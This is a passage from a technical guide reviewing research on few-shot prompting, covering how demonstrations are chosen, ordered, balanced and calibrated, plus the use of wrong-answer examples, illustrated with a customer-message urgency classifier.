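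Song and colleagues also proposed their own selector. They used a decision model, which returns a probability for each option it is given, to rate whether each candidate would be useful for a query. They then trained a small network to imitate the ratings. The network beat nearest-neighbour selection by 3.0 to 4.2 points on models with under 2 billion weights, but by only 0.6 to 1.8 points on the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The 0.6-point gain is within the noise for 2,500 test queries. Their results also show that adding examples can lower accuracy. Llama 3.2-1B classified 89.7% of film-review sentences correctly with no examples, but only 58.8% with the four nearest ones.

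*Meta-Sel* (2026) used a far simpler selector and found the same dependence on the model. The selector scores each candidate by word overlap with the query and by relative length, using weights fitted to predict whether two messages share a label. The fitted weight on length was close to zero, so the selector ranks candidates almost as word overlap alone would. In a test on bank customers' queries, the two methods scored 92.3% and 91.9%, a smaller gap than the variation between runs.

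The gains over random choice were sometimes very large. On the bank queries, Llama 2-7B rose from 2.1% to 81.1%, while the stronger GPT-OSS-20B rose from 83.9% to 92.3%. These queries have 77 possible labels, and five random demonstrations can show at most five of them, so retrieval probably helps partly by supplying the name of the right label. On another dataset, with 150 labels, GPT-OSS-20B did worse with *Meta-Sel*'s choices (84.6%) than with random ones (91.6%). The paper's explanation is that requests such as "set a reminder" and "set a timer" share most of their words but have different labels.

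The message task has only two labels, so retrieval can't help in this way. It could even do harm if all the nearest messages were urgent, as in the experiments described earlier where every demonstration had the same label. Retrieving the two nearest messages from each class avoids this.

### Longer prompts

Careful retrieval matters less when the prompt has room for many examples, at least in simple tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) compared random choice, BM25 and embeddings for detecting posts that promote illegal goods and services. With Mistral 7B and up to eight examples, both kinds of retrieval clearly beat random choice. The gap narrowed from about 32 examples when the model only had to separate illicit posts from harmless ones, but it remained when the model had to sort posts into 13 categories. This may be because 32 random examples include about 16 from each of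 two classes but only two or three from each of 13.

The paper's claim that prompting matched fine-tuning with 22 times fewer labels undercounts the labels needed for prompting. It compares the 200 demonstrations in each prompt with 4,480 training examples, but retrieval picks a different 200 for each query, so someone has to label the whole pool.

Searching for one fixed set also takes a lot of computation when prompts are long, because a standard language model compares every token with every other, and the computation grows with the square of the length. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models*, reduced this computation with state space models, which read a text once from start to end and keep a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to length. The researchers trained these models to compress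 50 demonstrations into the equivalent of 16 tokens. When the language model used the compressed version in place of the full text, its outputs changed by less than 0.7%.

Because each test took so little computation, they could score many random sets, rank the examples by average result much as CondAcc does, and keep the 50 best. On Qwen-3B this method averaged 85.0% over five tasks, about 6.5 points above BRIDGE, an earlier method that needed roughly 13 to 16 times as much computation. Choosing by embedding similarity averaged 63.4%. On a puzzle about flipping coins, similarity scored 45.5% and random choice scored 55.3%, probably because two coin puzzles can share nearly all their words and have opposite answers.

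### The price of a changing prompt

A fixed set also has a cost advantage, because providers usually charge less for the part of a prompt whose computation they have stored. This reuse, called prompt caching, works only up to the first token that differs from earlier prompts, so the instruction and fixed demonstrations should come first and the query last. Retrieved demonstrations change with each query, so neither they nor anything after them can come from the cache.

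Suppose that the instruction takes 200 tokens, each demonstration 40 and the query 50. For easy arithmetic, assume a price of $1 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached ones. These are round figures for illustration, and a company should replace them with its provider's current prices. Sorting 100,000 messages would then cost, for input alone:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Full-price tokens | Cached tokens | Cost |
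|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 | $25 |
| 8, fixed or retrieved, without caching | 570 | 0 | $57 |
| 100 fixed | 50 | 4,200 | $47 |
| 100 fixed, then 4 retrieved | 210 | 4,200 | $63 |
| 100 retrieved | 4,250 | 0 | $425 |

The first two rows leave out caching because providers may require a minimum prompt length, which short prompts don't reach. Providers may also charge extra to store a block and delete it if it goes unused for a while, so a company that receives one message an hour might save no money by caching.

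At these prices, a retrieved demonstration costs as much as ten cached ones, so eight retrieved demonstrations should be compared with a hundred fixed ones, which cost about the same, rather than with eight. With a pool of 200 messages, the company could put the whole pool in every prompt for $87 and skip selection. Retrieval makes more sense when the pool is too large for that, when there are many labels, or when the prompt has to stay short.

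## Setting the number, order and class balance

If the company puts the whole pool in the prompt, it doesn't have to choose among examples, but it still has to decide their order and how many of each class to include. If 5% of its mail is urgent and the 200 messages are a random sample, about ten will be urgent. The model may then favour the more common label, or whichever label comes last in the prompt.

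### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured these effects in GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 ten different sets of four labelled film reviews and tried each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing the order alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Another prompt, with one negative and one positive review, scored 88.5% with the positive review last and 51.3% with the negative review last.

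Zhao and colleagues attributed the instability to three kinds of label bias:

- **Majority-label bias** favours the label that appears most often in the prompt. It can make one demonstration worse than none. On a test with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9% when they added a single demonstration, because the model kept repeating its label.
- **Recency bias** favours labels near the end. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half of them were positive.
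- **Common-word bias** favours labels that are frequent words in the training text. On the 14-topic test, which had equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for example orders that work well across models and found none. They used four film reviews, two from each class, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. With one order, the largest GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next size down scored 51.6%. The rankings of the 24 orders on the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05. Patterns of labels, such as alternating the classes, transferred between models no better, so these results don't support a general rule like "put the rare class last".

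The largest model was much steadier on easy tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy on film reviews was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter version. But at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the larger model's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

### How much order matters in newer models

Order has a smaller but measurable effect on models from 2024 and 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of reordering a set with the effect of replacing its examples. They built ten sets per dataset, put each in ten random orders, and scored every prompt on 500 test items. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. The figures for some of the models, in percentage points, were:

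| Model | Same examples, different orders | Same order, different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

Part of this variation is chance. If 10% of the items are right with one order and wrong with another, equally good orders will still get different scores on 500 items, with a standard deviation across orders of about one point. Li and colleagues did not test the full GPT-5, so the table provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

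They also searched for good orders on labelled development items. On classification tasks, the best of 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, but with accuracy near 80% and a standard deviation of two points, an average order would already reach about 95%. The best order for one maths dataset did no better than average on another.

Gao and Gao offer a possible reason for the improvement since GPT-3. They found that shuffling twelve demonstrations left the average margin between labels unchanged. The model's attention favours later demonstrations, but other components, which they call brakes, cancel this effect. When they disabled 24 of these brakes, the model was biased toward whichever label came last. The effects cancel on average, so an individual prompt can still be biased.

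The position of the block of demonstrations matters too. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on five demonstrations in a fixed order. They moved the block between four places: the start or end of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the start or end of the user's message. The start of the system prompt worked best on average, and placing the demonstrations after the query, at the end of the user's message, generally worked worst. Larger models were less sensitive to position. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, moving the block from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of answers for Llama 3 3B and under 10% for Llama 3 70B. There were exceptions, such as the 70B model doing better on school maths with the demonstrations after the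 query.

This result is relevant to OpenAI's newer interface, which now places the text of the top-level "instructions" field after the input, according to the company's GPT-6.2 guide. Demonstrations kept in that field would therefore appear after the customer's message. The guide recommends putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input, where the provider can cache them. Fixed demonstrations belong there as well.

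Order matters less in prompts with many short demonstrations. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found almost identical scores for Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B whether demonstrations were in random order or sorted by similarity to the query, in either direction. Grouping demonstrations by label, as in a spreadsheet export sorted by label, is still a mistake. In Bertsch and colleagues' test with 151 labels and 1,169 demonstrations, it lowered the score of a version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points.

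Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tried five random orders at each prompt size on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. As they added demonstrations, results still varied little between orders for classification, but varied more for maths and for questions about detective stories, where the demonstrations were worked solutions. They gained up to 5.4 points on one maths task by arranging 64 solutions so that the subject changed gradually from one to the next.

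### Balanced or realistic classes

Adding urgent demonstrations usually makes the model answer "urgent" more often, so it misses fewer urgent messages but raises more false alarms. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) found this trade-off in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2-7B. As the share of positive film reviews in the prompt rose, accuracy increased on positive reviews and decreased on negative ones.

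Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages are urgent, and the company compares two prompts with these invented but plausible results:

| Demonstrations | Urgent messages found | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half urgent | 45 | 5 | 76 | 91.9% |
| 5% urgent | 35 | 15 | 19 | 96.6% |

The realistic prompt is more accurate, although it misses three times as many urgent messages. A program that labelled everything "not urgent" would be 95% accurate, which is also higher than the balanced prompt. Instead of comparing accuracy, the company should decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one urgent message. The balanced prompt misses ten fewer urgent messages but raises 57 more false alarms, so it is better if one miss is worse than 5.7 false alarms, as is surely the case when the message reports a burning charger.

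Theory leads to the same kind of answer. An idealized model would treat the share of urgent demonstrations as the share of urgent mail. With balanced demonstrations, it would label a message urgent whenever the text was more typical of urgent mail than of other mail. With 5% urgent demonstrations, the text would have to be 19 times as typical, because there are 19 other messages for each urgent one. Realistic demonstrations would give the fewest total errors, while balanced ones would be ideal if one miss were as bad as 19 false alarms. Real models follow the proportions only loosely, so choosing the balance still requires testing on the validation set.

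A short prompt can't match the real frequencies. Five per cent of eight demonstrations is less than half a message, and rounding down would leave only one label in the prompt, which caused the severe failures described earlier. Even 20 demonstrations would include just one urgent message, too few to show what kinds of message count as urgent. With four to 32 demonstrations, the company should therefore start with a balanced set. With 100 or more, it can compare a balanced set, a realistic one and one in between, such as a quarter urgent. It can also state the real frequency in the instruction, for example "About one message in 20 is urgent", and test whether that reduces false alarms.

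Tasks with more classes need more demonstrations to cover them all. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) sorts citations into six classes. Three demonstrations would leave half of these classes without an example, so the paper tests a set of six, one per class.

Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, used newer models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and EuroLLM) to find German social media posts that may be criminally defamatory, a rare class that made up about 13% of their data. Most of the models caught more of these posts when the demonstrations were balanced or the criminal examples came last. Realistic proportions, or putting the criminal examples first, made a positive answer more reliable. These choices barely changed the overall score of Gemma-4 26B, the best of the four models, and affected EuroLLM 22B most. The combination of balance and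 order that scored best on the development data did worse than the default on new posts, as one would expect if the differences were small and that combination had won by chance.

Their results also show that systems with similar scores can make different trade-offs between misses and false alarms. With balanced demonstrations, Gemma-4 26B scored 0.733 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes. It found 74% of the criminal posts, and 44.5% of the posts it flagged were criminal. A smaller, fine-tuned model scored 0.741, but it found only 43% of the criminal posts, and 70% of the posts it flagged were criminal. In a set of 1,000 posts that included 130 criminal ones, Gemma would miss about 34 and raise about 120 false alarms, while the fine-tuned model would miss about 74 and raise about 24.

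### Correcting the probabilities

If the model returns a probability for each label, a developer can correct a bias without changing the prompt. Zhao and colleagues called their method contextual calibration. It treats each probability as the product of the prompt's bias towards a label and the support that the query gives that label:

p(label | query) ∝ bias(label) × support(label, query)

An input with no content, such as "N/A", should support both labels equally, so its probabilities reveal the bias alone. Dividing by them leaves the support:

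support(label, query) ∝ p(label | query) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose that "N/A" gets 0.7 for "urgent" and 0.3 for "not urgent", and a customer's message gets 0.6 and 0.4. Then

urgent: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857  
not urgent: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333

Dividing each by their total, 2.190, gives 0.39 and 0.61. The label changes from "urgent" to "not urgent" because this prompt gives an empty message a higher "urgent" score than the customer's message got. With two labels, the procedure is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "urgent" from 0.5 to 0.7.

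Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three contentless inputs. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% on news topics, but only from 93.6% to 94.3% on film reviews, where there was little bias to remove. Lu and colleagues found that calibration improved GPT-2's accuracy but left large differences between demonstration orders. Contentless inputs are not all equally neutral, so the choice of input also affects accuracy. In one test, calibration raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" as the input and to 79.4% with "the man." as the input.

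Later methods estimate the bias from other inputs. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) describes domain-context calibration, which uses random words from the task's own texts, and batch calibration, which uses the average probability over a batch of real inputs. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) treats all these methods as different choices of cut-off for a two-label task. Batch calibration could be a poor choice for the message task. If "urgent" gets an average probability of 0.08 because most mail isn't urgent, the cut-off falls to 0.08, and many ordinary messages may be labelled urgent.

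Contextual calibration has a milder form of the same problem, because it adjusts the model to give each class equal probability on an empty message, however common each class really is. Its main advantage is that it needs no labels. A company with a labelled validation set can instead try different cut-offs and keep the one that best balances misses and false alarms. For one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the best cut-off was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy.

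Label length and retrieval can both complicate the calculation. "Not urgent" has more tokens than "urgent", and multiplying token probabilities tends to penalise longer labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for length before calibrating, but using one-token labels avoids the problem. With retrieval, each new set of demonstrations has its own bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that estimating this bias afresh for every query can take a prohibitive amount of computation. With three contentless inputs, each customer message would take four model calls.

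### When the model returns only answers

Calibration requires token probabilities, so it isn't possible with every model. OpenAI's guide tells developers moving to GPT-6.2 to remove the settings that request these probabilities, which leaves them with only the chosen label. Developers can still reduce the effect of order by running the same message with the demonstrations in several orders and taking the most common answer.

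Suppose a message gets the right label with 70% of orders. A majority vote over five random orders would be right 84% of the time. If only 30% of orders gave the right label, the vote would be right 16% of the time. Voting makes answers more consistent, but it can't remove a bias that every order shares, such as one caused by too many urgent demonstrations.

The company doesn't have to use a majority. It could treat a message as urgent if at least two of the five answers say so:

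| Message | Orders that answer "urgent" | Flagged by one run | Flagged by two or more of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, hard to recognise | 50% | 50% | 81% |
| Not urgent, slightly misleading | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Not urgent, very misleading | 30% | 30% | 47% |

The number of votes required acts like a probability threshold, and the company can choose it on the validation set. Five runs cost five times as much as one, although the provider can reduce this by caching the five fixed prompts. A cheaper version runs two orders on every message and adds three more only when the answers disagree. These calculations assume that errors on a given message are independent across orders, so the company should check that voting helps before paying for it.

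Lu and colleagues devised another method that needs only answers. They had the model write new, unlabelled inputs, labelled these with each order of the demonstrations, and preferred the order with the highest entropy:

entropy = −Σ share(label) × ln share(label)

With two labels, entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 0.69 if the answers split evenly. Low entropy therefore identifies orders that skew the answers towards one label, and using entropy together with a related measure improved results by an average of 13% in relative terms. But entropy would mislead the company, because even perfect answers on its mail would have an entropy of only 0.20. A better check is to have the model classify 1,000 recent messages with each candidate order. If the model marks 6%, 8% and 30% of them as urgent under three different orders, the company can discard the last order without labelling any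 messages by hand. A realistic share doesn't show that the model flagged the right messages, so the remaining orders still need a test on hand-labelled messages.

### How many demonstrations to use

The first long-context studies suggested using as many demonstrations as would fit. Bertsch and colleagues tested small open models on five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels. With a long-context version of Llama 2-7B, going from ten demonstrations to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and some results kept improving past 2,000. On bank customers' queries, retrieving demonstrations beat choosing them at random by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Agarwal and colleagues published similar work in 2024 and also tried model-written reasoning. Chung and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that many-shot prompts can compete with fine-tuning.

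*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reported log-linear gains for Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine of ten image datasets. Log-linear means that each doubling of the number of demonstrations adds about the same amount, so going from 500 to 1,000 helps about as much as going from five to ten. GPT-4o improved less steadily.

The stronger models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off sooner on Bertsch and colleagues' 151-label task, and part of their gain came from giving fewer answers outside the list of labels. A company that sorts mail into two classes, with a schema that allows only those two labels, can't gain in that way. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* found that performance generally rose, levelled off, and then fell as the prompt approached the model's maximum length.

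In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) found declines in much shorter prompts and called the effect over-prompting. They gave seven models up to 160 demonstrations and asked them to separate software requirements that describe a function from those that describe a quality, such as speed. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 demonstrations and then gradually got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

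The number of demonstrations may not be the whole cause. Tang and colleagues chose the examples that shared the most words with each query, so every increase in number also added less similar examples. The best number also depends on the task. When they relabelled a dataset to match a newer industry standard and merged some classes, all the models needed fewer demonstrations to perform best. Tang and colleagues suggest that the new labels fitted what the models had already learned, although having fewer classes probably helped as well. By the same reasoning, a company whose definition of "urgent" differs from everyday usage may benefit from more demonstrations.

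Other studies put the turning point at different numbers:

- On classifying rows of tables, *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) found that performance declined after 16 demonstrations, in tests that included Mistral 7B.
- On algebra, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 models levelled off at about ten and mostly got worse beyond 50.
- On the German posts, Gnadt and colleagues got the largest average gain from going from four to eight. Gemma-4 26B then declined slightly, while the three weaker models kept improving up to 32.

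Studies disagree on whether reasoning models benefit from more demonstrations. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost accuracy on graduate-level science questions with each added demonstration. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) tested the DeepSeek-R1 family on a 2024 maths competition with zero to five demonstrations. One demonstration was best or nearly best for most model sizes, and further demonstrations often lowered the score. But in Chung and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models kept improving up to 128 worked solutions. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while the model wrote 24% less reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, got worse with more solutions.

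The choice of examples may explain some of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues used the dataset's reference solutions and many examples from the same branch of maths, which give a model more chance to pick up a common method than one or two examples from a varied competition. In any case, a gain from 16 to 128 solutions doesn't establish that 128 are better than none.

### A procedure for setting all three

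For the message task, the company could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the price of a miss.** Decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed urgent message, say ten. Score each prompt by its false alarms plus ten times its misses, weighted to the real 5%. The validation set should include about 100 urgent messages.
2. **Start small and balanced.** Use two urgent and two other messages, mixed together and placed before the query.
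3. **Increase the number.** Try 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations, with three random draws at each size above zero. On 400 validation messages, these 13 prompts take 5,200 calls. Keep the smallest number whose average score is about as good as the best. Go beyond 32 only if the score is still clearly improving.
4. **Adjust the balance.** At the chosen number, compare half urgent with a quarter urgent. In a prompt of 100 or more, try 5% as well. If the model returns probabilities, adjust the cut-off first, since that needs no new calls.
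5. **Check the order.** Run five random orders on the same messages. If their scores are close, keep any one of them. If they differ widely, try voting, or test 16 orders and keep the best.
6. **Confirm the result.** Compare the finished prompt with the zero-shot prompt on the final test set, using the paired test described earlier.
7. **Watch the share of urgent labels.** Record it each week. If it jumps from 6% to 15%, either the mail or the model has changed, and someone should read a sample of the flagged messages before changing the prompt.

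## Showing wrong answers alongside right ones

The demonstrations in the message prompt all show an output that the company wants. A prompt can also show an unwanted output, marked as wrong, in the hope that the model will avoid the same mistake. The evidence that this helps is contradictory. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gained almost ten points with GPT-3.5-Turbo by adding wrong answers to the prompt, as reported in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. With the same family of models, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) scored six points lower with a contrastive prompt than with two random correct examples, as reported in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*. The two studies differed in what their prompts showed and in their baselines.

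### Four ways to use a mistake

Suppose that the company also wants a model to calculate refunds. When a customer returns one item from a discounted order, the company refunds the discounted price, but the model sometimes refunds the full price. The plainest prompt shows only a right answer:

```
Work out the refund for the returned item.

A customer orders three chargers at £12 each, with £6 off the order, and returns one. The right answer is a £10 refund, because the order cost 3 × 12 − 6 = £30, or £10 per charger.

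Order: 2 lamps at £25 each, £10 off the order. One lamp returned.
Right answer:
```

A contrastive demonstration adds a wrong answer to the same question:

```
Work out the refund for the returned item.

Order: A customer bought 3 chargers at £12 each, with £6 off the order, and returned one.
Wrong answer: Each charger cost £12, so the refund is £12.
Right answer: The order cost 3 × 12 − 6 = £30, so each charger cost £10 and the refund is £10.

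Order: 2 lamps at £25 each, £10 off the order. One lamp returned.
Right answer:
```

The prompt can also explain the mistake:

```
Work out the refund for the returned item.

Order: A customer bought 3 chargers at £12 each, with £6 off the order, and returned one.
Wrong answer: Each charger cost £12, so the refund is £12.
Why it is wrong: £12 is the price before the discount.
Right answer: The order cost 3 × 12 − 6 = £30, so each charger cost £10 and the refund is £10.

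Order: 2 lamps at £25 each, £10 off the order. One lamp returned.
Right answer:
```

Or it can leave out the wrong answer and keep only the lesson, as a general principle:

```
Work out the refund for the returned item.
Refund what the customer paid for the item, after any discount on the order.

A customer orders three chargers at £12 each, with £6 off the order, and returns one. In the right answer, the order cost 3 × 12 − 6 = £30, so each charger cost £10 and the refund is £10.

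Order: 2 lamps at £25 each, £10 off the order. One lamp returned.
Right answer:
```

Wrong answers are less informative in the message task because it has only two labels. Marking a message "urgent" already implies that "not urgent" is wrong, so a contrastive demonstration can add emphasis but no new information unless it includes reasoning. This may be why most of the research concerns maths and other tasks where a model can go wrong in many ways.

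### Early results

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition and correct and incorrect examples, all with short explanations. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these parts and tested each version on new tasks, using the same combination as in training. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. With a definition and two correct examples, the model scored 54.3. Adding two incorrect examples left the score unchanged, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6. Wang and colleagues write that negative examples "help a little bit", but these figures show no gain. The researchers suggest that more powerful models might benefit.

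Other early work put faulty reasoning in the prompt without marking it as faulty. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) replaced the reasoning in three worked examples with nonsensical steps that still reached the right answers, and reported gains equivalent to those from valid reasoning. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) rewrote the reasoning in every demonstration so that little of it was valid. Chia and colleagues cite it as evidence that invalid reasoning can work about as well as valid reasoning.

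Chia and colleagues therefore tried showing both right and wrong explanations, labeled as such. To make a wrong explanation, their software shuffles the numbers, equations and names in a right one. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The right explanation goes from 6 pages to 12 pages a week to 624 pages a year. The shuffled one starts with "12*52=624 pages a week" and ends with 12 pages a year.

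With four demonstrations, showing wrong explanations alongside right ones raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems from 69.2% to 79.0%. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-step factual questions, it rose from 40.8% to 56.8%. Scores improved on all seven datasets, by 4 to 16 points. However, these contrastive prompts contained about twice as much explanation as the ordinary ones, and Chia and colleagues did not compare them with equally long prompts that contained only correct explanations.

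### Wrong answers with and without explanations

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, made that comparison and also tested whether a wrong answer needs an explanation. They used seven models: Llama 3 70B, WizardLM, Titan Text G1 Express, and two versions each of Cohere's Command R and Command R+. The maths problems came from GSM8K, ASDiv, AQuA and PRM800K. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, which showed right answers only, both wrong and right answers, or both plus an explanation of the mistake. The wrong answers were real mistakes by weaker models, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

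The models did four tasks: solving new problems, correcting wrong answers, judging whole answers, and judging single steps of reasoning. Adding wrong answers without explanations beat showing right answers alone in 85% of combinations of model, dataset and task, and beat adding wrong answers with explanations in 88%. For correcting answers, its average lead was 4.4 points over right answers alone and 2.2 over wrong answers with explanations. For judging answers, the average leads were 5.6 and 6.2 points.

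Tasks that involve correcting or judging wrong answers favour the contrastive prompt, because it includes wrong answers and the prompt with only right answers does not. Solving new problems is closer to what most prompts are for, and the contrastive prompt's average lead there was smaller, at 1.6 points over right answers alone and 1.9 over explained mistakes. Its lead over right answers alone was 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on AQuA, but only 0.5 on PRM800K, and there was no gain on ASDiv.

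Alazraki and colleagues also tested 14 right answers, which take up about as much space as eight pairs of wrong and right ones. The percentages of GSM8K problems that six of the models solved were:

| Model | 8 right | 8 wrong, explained, and 8 right | 8 wrong and 8 right | 14 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 63.1 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 77.2 |
| Command R, newer version | 78.9 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
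| Command R+, newer version | 75.6 | 82.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| WizardLM | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.0 |

The original Command R did better with right answers alone (63.1%) than with wrong ones added (60.5%). It also lost 7.5 points on ASDiv. Most of the average gain on GSM8K came from the two versions of Command R+, which improved almost as much with six more right answers instead. Averaged over the six models in the table, adding wrong answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with about 3.5 for adding more right answers.

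Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the wrong answers and not from the longer prompt, because the pairs beat 14 right answers in over 80% of cases, a count that again includes the correcting and judging jobs. For solving GSM8K problems, however, the table suggests that most of the gain comes from the longer prompt. The pairs did better on the competition problems of PRM800K, where they beat 14 right answers for six of the seven models. But adding six right answers to the original eight had lowered the average score there, and the pairs were only half a point ahead of the original eight.

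Explaining mistakes could still be useful despite these poor results. GPT-4's explanations made the prompts longer, and some may have been vague or wrong. Four annotators also graded the models' own explanations of whether an answer was correct, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The grades averaged 1.01 when the prompt included explained mistakes, 0.98 when the mistakes were unexplained and 0.68 when the prompt had only right answers. The models could therefore infer much of what was wrong by comparing the right and wrong answers.

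### When the wrong answer has no right answer beside it

Liang and colleagues used a different kind of contrastive prompt. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer a set of questions without demonstrations, then sorted the results into successes and failures. For each query, the prompt contained the most similar success and the most similar failure. These usually came from different questions, so the model saw a wrong answer without the right answer to the same question.

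On GSM8K, this prompt scored 71.7%. Two random correct examples scored 77.7%, and step-by-step reasoning with no examples scored 78.3%. Two correct examples chosen by similarity scored 73.1%, so replacing one of them with a wrong answer lowered the score by 1.4 points. The wrong answer therefore probably caused only a small part of the six-point gap to random examples. Across the seven datasets, the prompt with a wrong answer scored lower than the two similar correct examples on four and exactly the same on three. Three exact ties would be an odd coincidence and may be an error in the table.

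Liang and colleagues' own method uses failures only to find better correct examples. For each query, it works as follows:

1. Find the most similar success.
2. Find the most similar failure.
3. Find the success that is most similar to that failure.
4. Put the two successes in the prompt and leave the failure out.

In the message task, the query might be "No panic, but the plug on my kettle gets rather hot." The nearest success might be a question about how long the kettle takes to boil, labelled "not urgent". The nearest failure might be the polite message about the burning charger. A search from that message could find "There's smoke coming out of my charger!", which the model correctly labels as urgent. The prompt would then contain an ordinary kettle question and a report of a dangerous fault, but no mistakes.

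This method scored 78.6% on GSM8K, only 0.3 points above the zero-shot prompt, a gap that noise could easily produce. The gain was larger on a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Random examples scored 76.0% on that task, this method scored 76.5%, and a version that found both examples through failures scored 83.3%.

A study of computer programs compared right, wrong and mixed examples more directly. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked models for loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it, and software can use it to prove that the program is correct. If x and y start equal and each pass adds 1 to both, "x = y" is an invariant and "x > y" is not. For each of 210 problems, the models had 50 attempts, and an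 automatic checker tested the answers. The percentages of problems solved at least once were:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Mistral-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 21 |
| Right answers | 76 | 73 |
| Wrong answers, each with the reason it failed | 34 | 23 |
| Both | 71 | 68 |

The paper's text gives 61% instead of 71% for GPT-4o with both right and wrong answers, but both figures are below the 76% for right answers alone. The gap between 71% and 76% is about ten problems, so the evidence that adding wrong answers to right ones did harm is fairly weak. Wrong answers alone were clearly a poor substitute for right ones. Knowing that "x > y" is false rules out one statement and leaves countless others. The right answers may also have been unusually helpful, because the examples were chosen for their similarity to the query. In the only match the paper prints, the retrieved problem differs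 from the query in a single condition.

Akhond and colleagues also asked the models to repair their own failed invariants. GPT-4o repaired 6% when the prompt identified the failed condition and 16% when the prompt also included variable values that broke it, so even an accurate, specific explanation of a mistake usually did not lead to a correct answer.

### Turning mistakes into principles

A developer can also use a model to turn mistakes into advice and then leave the wrong answers out of the prompt. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, call their version LEAP. It starts with the few labelled examples that would be in the prompt anyway, usually three:

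1. The model answers each example 15 times, without demonstrations and with some randomness.
2. LEAP keeps the wrong answers.
3. The model sees each wrong answer next to the right one, explains the mistake, and writes down a lesson for similar questions.
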